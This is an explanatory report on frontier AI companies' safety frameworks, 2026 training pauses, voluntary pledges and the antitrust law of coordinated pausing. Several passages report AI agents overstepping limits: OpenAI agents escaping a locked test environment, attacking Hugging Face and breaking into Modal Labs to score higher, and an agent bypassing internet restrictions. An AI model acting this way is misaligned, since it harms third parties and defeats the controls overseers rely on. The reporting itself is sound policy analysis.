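The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the danger. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules after the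 Hugging Face incident.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a vaguer clause. It says that society is protected only if all relevant developers take similar precautions, and that Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether they do.

| Framework | What can loosen the company's restraint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The lack of a significant lead |
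| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's release of a high-risk system with weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers' failure to adopt similar measures |

Anthropic's current condition is probably the easiest to meet. OpenAI can relax only if a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic can relax if a competitor is merely close, and Amodei says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also makes a broader promise in his November essay, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

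Each company also decides for itself when it has crossed one of its own thresholds, and under a voluntary policy, outsiders who disagree cannot make it act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On her reading, Anthropic has crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

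### What the companies held back in 2026

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. Axios reports that the agents had escaped a locked test environment and also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on the test.

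Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

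OpenAI soon had to stop again, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted the run, then suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

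| Company | What it held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | From February | About four months |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models due for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Disclosed 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Most work with its most capable models | By 25 September | Until it trusted new safeguards |
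| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Due in October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Until it flags misuse better |

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. Anthropic says no incident prompted its pretraining delay, so that delay is the clearest case of unilateral restraint in the table.

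Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises several other voluntary measures from Amodei's November essay. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own, improving its training environments and data, and checking whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it trains models with them.

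Much of this work also benefits Anthropic commercially. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could misuse the model or give it to a competitor, so even a company that cared only about its lead would have good reason to secure them. The delay to pretraining and the hold on releases are better tests of what a company will give up.

### What the pauses cost

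Nobody can isolate how much each company lost by pausing, because nobody knows how it would have done without the pause. In the same months, rivals released new models, demand for AI grew quickly and Anthropic went public, so the available figures set only rough bounds on the loss.

Amodei's most specific admission concerns Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes him as writing that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Even so, Financial Express' *Anthropic warns 'self-improving AI' could arrive sooner than expected* put the company's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and expected it to reach $50 billion by the end of June. Revenue might have grown faster still with Mythos on general sale, but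 customers clearly kept buying Anthropic's other models while it held back its best one.

The same figures give a rough upper limit on the direct cost of the later delay. Anthropic was adding nearly $1.6 billion of annualised revenue a week in the first half of the year. If a six-week delay stopped that growth entirely, annualised revenue would end up about $9.5 billion lower, or roughly $800 million a month. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models. The calculation leaves out losses from customers who switch to a rival permanently.

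OpenAI's revenue figures are weaker evidence. Press reports put its annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion in late September, a period that includes both of its pauses. The second figure comes from unnamed sources, and such a large jump in six weeks may partly reflect different ways of counting. A pause in training also mainly affects models that customers can't buy yet, so any lost revenue would appear months later.

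OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around when OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left a gap of at most eight weeks.

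According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on 30 November, when the essay brought the delay into the news. But MSCI added the company to its global indexes the same day, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, but that fall can't be attributed to the essay because a general sell-off in AI stocks was under way.

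### How much Anthropic really slowed down

The cost of a pause depends on how much it slows the company, which outsiders can't check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another replies that after such a public promise, an employee would expose a fake pause. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company that misleads investors can face legal penalties.

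Even a real delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main results of an 11-week METR investigation. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes most of the increase to AI. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and continued at the faster rate for the rest of the year, it would still advance about 1.7 times as far as in a full year at the old rate.

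Holding back a release slows development even less. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable one estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without it. Such self-reports are unreliable, but they suggest why a developer might withhold a model from customers without much fear of falling behind.

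In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, lists the company's steps away from slowing down, including deals for $500 billion of compute, an in-house chip team, heavy spending on automated research and the loss of its promise to pause. Amodei answers with a list of expensive choices, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that circumstances left it little choice in several cases. The two lists can both be accurate, because a company can give up income for safety and still spend far more on getting ahead.

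### Whether caution pays for itself

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks companies already have reason to fix unsafe models and don't need an industrywide slowdown. He gave Meta's delay of its Muse AI launch as an example, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A developer whose model misbehaves can lose customers and be sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

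OpenAI's summer pause fits Zuckerberg's argument, because no law required the company to stop. The events of autumn fit less well, because another agent escaped its restrictions only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. His argument is weakest for shared risk. Hugging Face had to deal with an attack by a model it didn't build, and OpenAI will bear that harm in full only if courts, customers or regulators make it pay. After a large enough disaster, no company could compensate everyone it had hurt.

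Amodei makes a more ambitious claim, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that when a developer becomes known for a safety practice, staff, customers and journalists favour that developer, and its rivals copy the practice to win them back. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in it after a few candidates have done so.

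The history of safety frameworks partly supports his view. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Google DeepMind published its own framework eight months after Anthropic, although governments were also asking for such policies. Customers also sometimes reward a company for acting on principle. Atlas Daily, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused demands from the Pentagon. But that refusal concerned how the military could use Anthropic's models, and downloads after a public quarrel don't show that customers would wait longer for a product.

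Amodei admits that the mechanism has a built-in difficulty, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore starts two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That is a bad trade if Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, as he believes. He also suspects that some job candidates tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

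Rivals should be quickest to copy measures that barely slow them down. A company can publish a framework or adopt a new set of tests and keep developing at the same pace, but a rival that copied a six-week delay would lose six weeks. No rival has announced a matching delay to pretraining, although the essay is too recent for this to be strong evidence.

### Embedded evaluators as a test of the race to the top

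On 12 September, Amodei and Altman both promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, under Amodei's terms, evaluators would talk directly to staff and publish without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Altman's promise came so quickly that it looks like a clear success for the race to the top.

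The companies were more guarded once they had to agree on details. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic later became more flexible and announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. By December 2026 the two programmes differed considerably:

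| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with the deepest access | Six METR staff | Staff from four organisations, each with its own topic |
| Scope | Roughly the access of internal risk teams | Selected models, training runs and records |
| Closed to evaluators | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages and, for two of the four organisations, apparently most contact with employees |
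| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI's arrangements are also temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

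Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

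Anthropic gives independent evaluators three levels of access and reserves the fullest for METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working at the lowest level and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't release everything relevant to its safety work, partly because details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive.

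Competition spread the promise within a day but probably also weakened it, because each company has secrets that its evaluators need and its rivals want. One example is METR's investigation of Anthropic's research, which began before the September promise and is separate from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing a roadmap to faster progress would be worse.

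Other influences on OpenAI also complicate the test. After the promises but before the OpenAI programme, the companies pledged in the White House Accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its programme as partly a way of keeping that pledge. OpenAI was also under pressure over Hugging Face. Anthropic's example may have been enough to get Altman's promise, but the programme OpenAI put in place could owe as much to the accord.

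## Do joint pledges without penalties slow the race?

A company that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals will too, and a joint pledge is the easiest way to give it. AI developers have made three large pledges to governments, none of which carries a penalty: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Only the Seoul commitments ever require a company to stop developing a model, and several signatories have since weakened their own promises to stop.

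### What a pledge adds to separate promises

Companies that sign the same text publicly accept a common standard that outsiders can compare them against. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes three ways this can change behaviour without penalties. Members can embarrass those that lag behind, new values can spread through the industry, and companies can learn from each other what works.

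They also describe how a pledge can fail. Companies with poor records may join to improve their image (adverse selection), and members may adopt the outward form of the standard but skip the costly work (moral hazard). A pledge can even become a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when both have signed it. Companies that don't sign can carry on as before.

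### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, none of which limited the speed of AI development. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report security flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on capabilities and safety, and study AI's risks to society. The eighth commitment, to help solve major social problems, encouraged progress because it included supporting the development of frontier AI.

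In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

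The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher. This may mean that membership and time help companies keep their promises, or that the developers with the largest safety teams joined first.

The scores can be too low or too high. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret, and some signatories develop few models of their own, so the 17 percent probably understates how well they protect weights. But companies also got credit for what they said about themselves, without an outside check. The scores also don't separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway. Nobody had set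 up a way to monitor the commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they have done.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The signatories come from several countries and include three Chinese developers, so the pledge reaches further than any national rule.

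It also goes further than the White House commitments because each company must publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risk below those thresholds. This promise does limit development, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

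The frameworks were due in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to keep some part of the pledge. By November, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework.

The twelve frameworks that companies did publish were mostly vague. Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent, three times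 the median. The companies had copied relatively little of what was best in each other's frameworks, even though they could read them.

Schaffelder and colleagues scored companies' promises, which were often worded too loosely for anyone to tell whether they had been kept. In a July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Tegmark chairs, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". All four companies are covered by the Seoul commitments, but that pledge lets them set their own thresholds, so they could make these changes without clearly breaking it.

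The institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. xAI and Mistral failed, as did DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that isn't among the Seoul signatories. The institute wants stricter regulation and may grade harshly, but its finding on pause commitments is consistent with the changes in the companies' policies. None of these assessments measures whether a pledge delayed a model.

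### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. All the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models entered other organisations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four such cases at Anthropic and incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

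The two-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
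3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that the public never sees. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may expose them to antitrust claims.

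The accord sets no penalties and doesn't mention the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. It doesn't require companies to publish the results. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law at some point.

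OpenAI counts its November evaluator programme towards the accord, but it and Anthropic had promised to give evaluators access before the signing. The accord could make more difference at Google, Meta and xAI, if they had not already planned something similar.

### What the accord does in Gan's model

Gan applies his model of three racing developers to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the race. Each developer can still choose how much compute to use for research, and gains as much as before from finishing early.

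The audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more safety research. To see how much, Gan raises the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety from 5 percent to 10 and then 25 percent. The accord doesn't require any such increase, so Gan is testing a generous version of it.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute that racing developers spend on research | Probability of catastrophe in a race | Probability under a common rule |
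|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Extra safety work makes each advance less dangerous, so developers do more research. If they had kept research at 50 percent, a 25 percent safety share would have reduced the risk to about 46 percent by Gan's formulas. The additional research cancels about a quarter of the improvement. In this model, a shared limit on research with safety still at 5 percent reduces the risk to 5.8 percent, far more than a fivefold increase in safety spending does.

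Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and research stayed at 50 percent of compute, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing developers would respond by raising research to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. When they spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on research, they have none left for customers. This doesn't hurt them in the model, because Gan leaves customer income out of what they try to maximise. Real developers need that income to buy more chips, so some of the safety compute would probably come out of research. The common rule in the last column is also close to a halt, which few governments would accept.

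Gan doesn't model the audits themselves. An auditor who finds a gap through which a model could escape might prevent an accident, even if the company's safety spending stays the same. This is the best argument for the accord, and it holds even if the accord doesn't slow any company down.

A stronger pledge could include a limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan thinks companies wouldn't keep to it, because each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they might, provided they can watch each other's progress. The accord's auditors could supply that information, but the text gives rivals no right to see it. Writing the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

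### Forty years of evidence from chemicals

No AI pledge is old enough to show what happens to such pledges over decades. The best-studied comparison is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so every company had an interest in improving the others' behaviour.

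The association's roughly 180 members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, much as frontier developers now set their own risk thresholds, and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

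King and Lenox studied US government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. The design has three useful results:

- Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, and so were companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch. The second group fits the theory that poor performers seek the protection of a good name.
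- Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year on the study's scale, about a ninth of the usual variation in a company's yearly change.
- After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points. Members' rate rose by only about two.

The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress, but that wouldn't show that the programme had caused it. Lenox attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox suggest the programme may even have helped by drawing attention to companies that hadn't joined.

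Their evidence that members did worse isn't conclusive, because the gap stopped being statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the test allowing for those differences relied on the few plants that joined or left, and on unreliable production figures. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

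Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, Dow Chemical might join because a plant in New Jersey faces local pressure, which wouldn't directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. With data from 1988 to 2001, they still found no average reduction in pollution among members, and some of their estimates showed an increase.

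### What outside certification changed

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no measurable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant average effect.

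These results raise doubts about the accord's third layer, although certification could still have an effect that is too small to detect or limited to certain plants. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own procedures can approve a company whose procedures achieve little. The original Responsible Care codes had this weakness because they prescribed management practices but let each company set its own targets. The accord's outside auditor likewise assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends.

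The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for similar non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction Responsible Care caused.

The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also began as self-regulation, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that it had fewer members than Responsible Care, that regulation limited competition between them, and that a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier developers are also few, but they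 compete fiercely, and the accord gives no regulator the power to shut anything down.

### Who pays for a pledge

Companies that take a pledge seriously hire auditors, give up staff and compute, and may release products later than they otherwise would. A company that signs and does little avoids most of this expense and can still tell customers that it meets the industry's standard. Under the accord, a company that chooses a demanding auditor gets the same public credit as one that chooses a lenient auditor, unless the first company publishes the results.

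Companies that never sign can also benefit. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that a company can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as successful lobbying, without joining. If the accord persuades Congress that a new law is unnecessary, developers that didn't sign escape regulation too. In the chemical industry, however, the programme may have hurt outsiders by turning public pressure on them.

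The harm from one company's failure also often spreads to the whole industry, as Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. After Bhopal, people distrusted chemical companies that had nothing to do with Union Carbide. A serious accident at one careless signatory of the accord could damage the reputations of the other five, including any that had paid for every safeguard they promised.

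## Can rival companies legally agree to slow down?

Under US law, an AI developer may slow down on its own, and rivals may share much of their safety research. A private agreement among rivals to develop AI more slowly is far riskier. A court could treat it as a cartel (a group of competitors that agree to compete less) and order the developers to pay customers three times what the customers lost. The White House Accord avoids most of this danger because it sets no common speed. An agreement strong enough to slow rivals down would need firm promises, checks and penalties, which would all help a plaintiff prove that a cartel existed.

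### Why a slowdown looks like a cartel

Cartels usually raise prices or cut output. If the largest steelmakers agree to make 10 percent less steel, customers pay more. AI developers that paused together would also supply less than they would under competition, so customers would wait longer for better models. The developers' motive might be safety, but a judge can't easily tell a sincere motive from a pretext, and companies may gain from a slowdown in ways that have nothing to do with safety.

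Suppose instead that racing does no harm in the invented example with three developers. Each developer then ends up with 10 if all three race and 9 if all three slow down, so none of them wants a limit. Now suppose that a joint slowdown also saves each of them 2 in training costs, the saving that The American Conservative suspects they are after. Each then ends up with 11 by slowing down together, so all three favour the limit, although it protects nobody and customers get worse models.

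Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts take this to mean unreasonable restraints only. As the law firm Holland & Knight explains, they have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable:

- Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or automatically. They include price fixing, rigged bids, dividing up markets, and "naked" limits on output, which have no purpose except to reduce competition. The court doesn't ask whether the agreement did any good.
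- Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. They look at what the restraint does and why the companies adopted it, then weigh its benefits for competition against its harms.

Courts could easily treat a pause as automatically illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors automatically. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because college football teams can't offer a league without some common rules. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with the others.

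Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A company can legally slow down because it sees its rivals slowing down, as long as it decides independently. The mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model could be legal if companies relied on public information and exchanged no promises. But restraint is hardest to sustain when companies can't see each other's progress, and showing it to each other privately gives a court evidence of an agreement.

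### Why safety is a difficult defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule in its code of ethics that banned competitive bidding. It argued that engineers who competed on price would produce cheap, dangerous designs. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for the profession, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. The court called the safety argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

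This ruling would cause trouble for AI developers even if their agreement weren't automatically illegal. Under the rule of reason, a court looks for benefits such as better or cheaper products, and a lower chance of disaster isn't clearly one of them. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling may forbid agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. The expert also fears that once safety can excuse an anticompetitive agreement, other fashionable social goals will be accepted as excuses too.

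AI developers could try to distinguish their case from the engineers'. Felstead points out that the worst risks of AI fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the companies, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. Developers could also argue that preventing a catastrophe protects competition, because companies can't compete in a ruined industry. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's both support this argument, because in them a disaster at one company ends the profits of all.

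The argument has a better chance than a plain appeal to safety because it concerns competition itself. But the court would have to believe that the danger was large and that the agreement reduced it. Gan discusses estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranging from about 5 to 75 percent, and a judge would have no settled way to choose among them.

### Four versions of coordinated pausing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

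The scheme comes in four versions, and the legal risk depends on what obliges the other developers to stop:

| Version | Why other developers stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised each other to stop | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pause | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
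| Legal duty | A law requires them to stop | Low |

Suppose a model built by OpenAI fails a test for hacking ability. Under the voluntary version, Google can read the result and keep developing its own models. Under a pausing agreement, Google has to stop because it promised OpenAI it would. Felstead thinks a court could automatically condemn that promise as a naked limit on output.

With a mutual auditor, Google and OpenAI each sign a contract with the auditor but not with each other. But OpenAI's failed test still halts Google's work, so the separate contracts work much like a direct agreement. Competition lawyers call this "hub-and-spoke" because competitors coordinate through a common partner, and courts can treat it as a single conspiracy. If the law requires Google to stop, its compliance is not a conspiracy, even if every competitor does the same.

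The antitrust risk is therefore greatest when companies agree to pause without a law requiring it. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and consequences for leaving, also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Customers wait just as long under a legal duty to pause as under an agreement with the same terms, but only the agreement exposes the companies to antitrust claims.

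The embedded evaluators pose less legal risk. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has promised to stop because of what METR finds at the other. Pachocki's common thresholds are closer to an agreement to pause, because developers would promise each other to observe them. The legal risk would be much lower if each developer adopted its own threshold without waiting for the others.

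A conditional promise is harder to classify. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. This announcement alone is not an agreement, but it might become one if a rival publicly accepted the offer. OpenAI's charter raises a similar question. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance.

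### Why companies may lobby for the same limit

Companies that cannot legally agree on a limit among themselves can still campaign together for a law that imposes it. This rule, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, is named after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, decided in 1961, railroads had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit competitors from trying together to persuade the government to pass or enforce a law, even if they want to damage a rival.

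In the second case, in 1965, large coal companies and a miners' union had asked the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage in certain coal contracts. Smaller companies allegedly couldn't afford it. The court extended the protection to lobbying executive officials, again regardless of motive. The doctrine protects people's right to petition their government and leaves public officials to decide whether to restrict competition.

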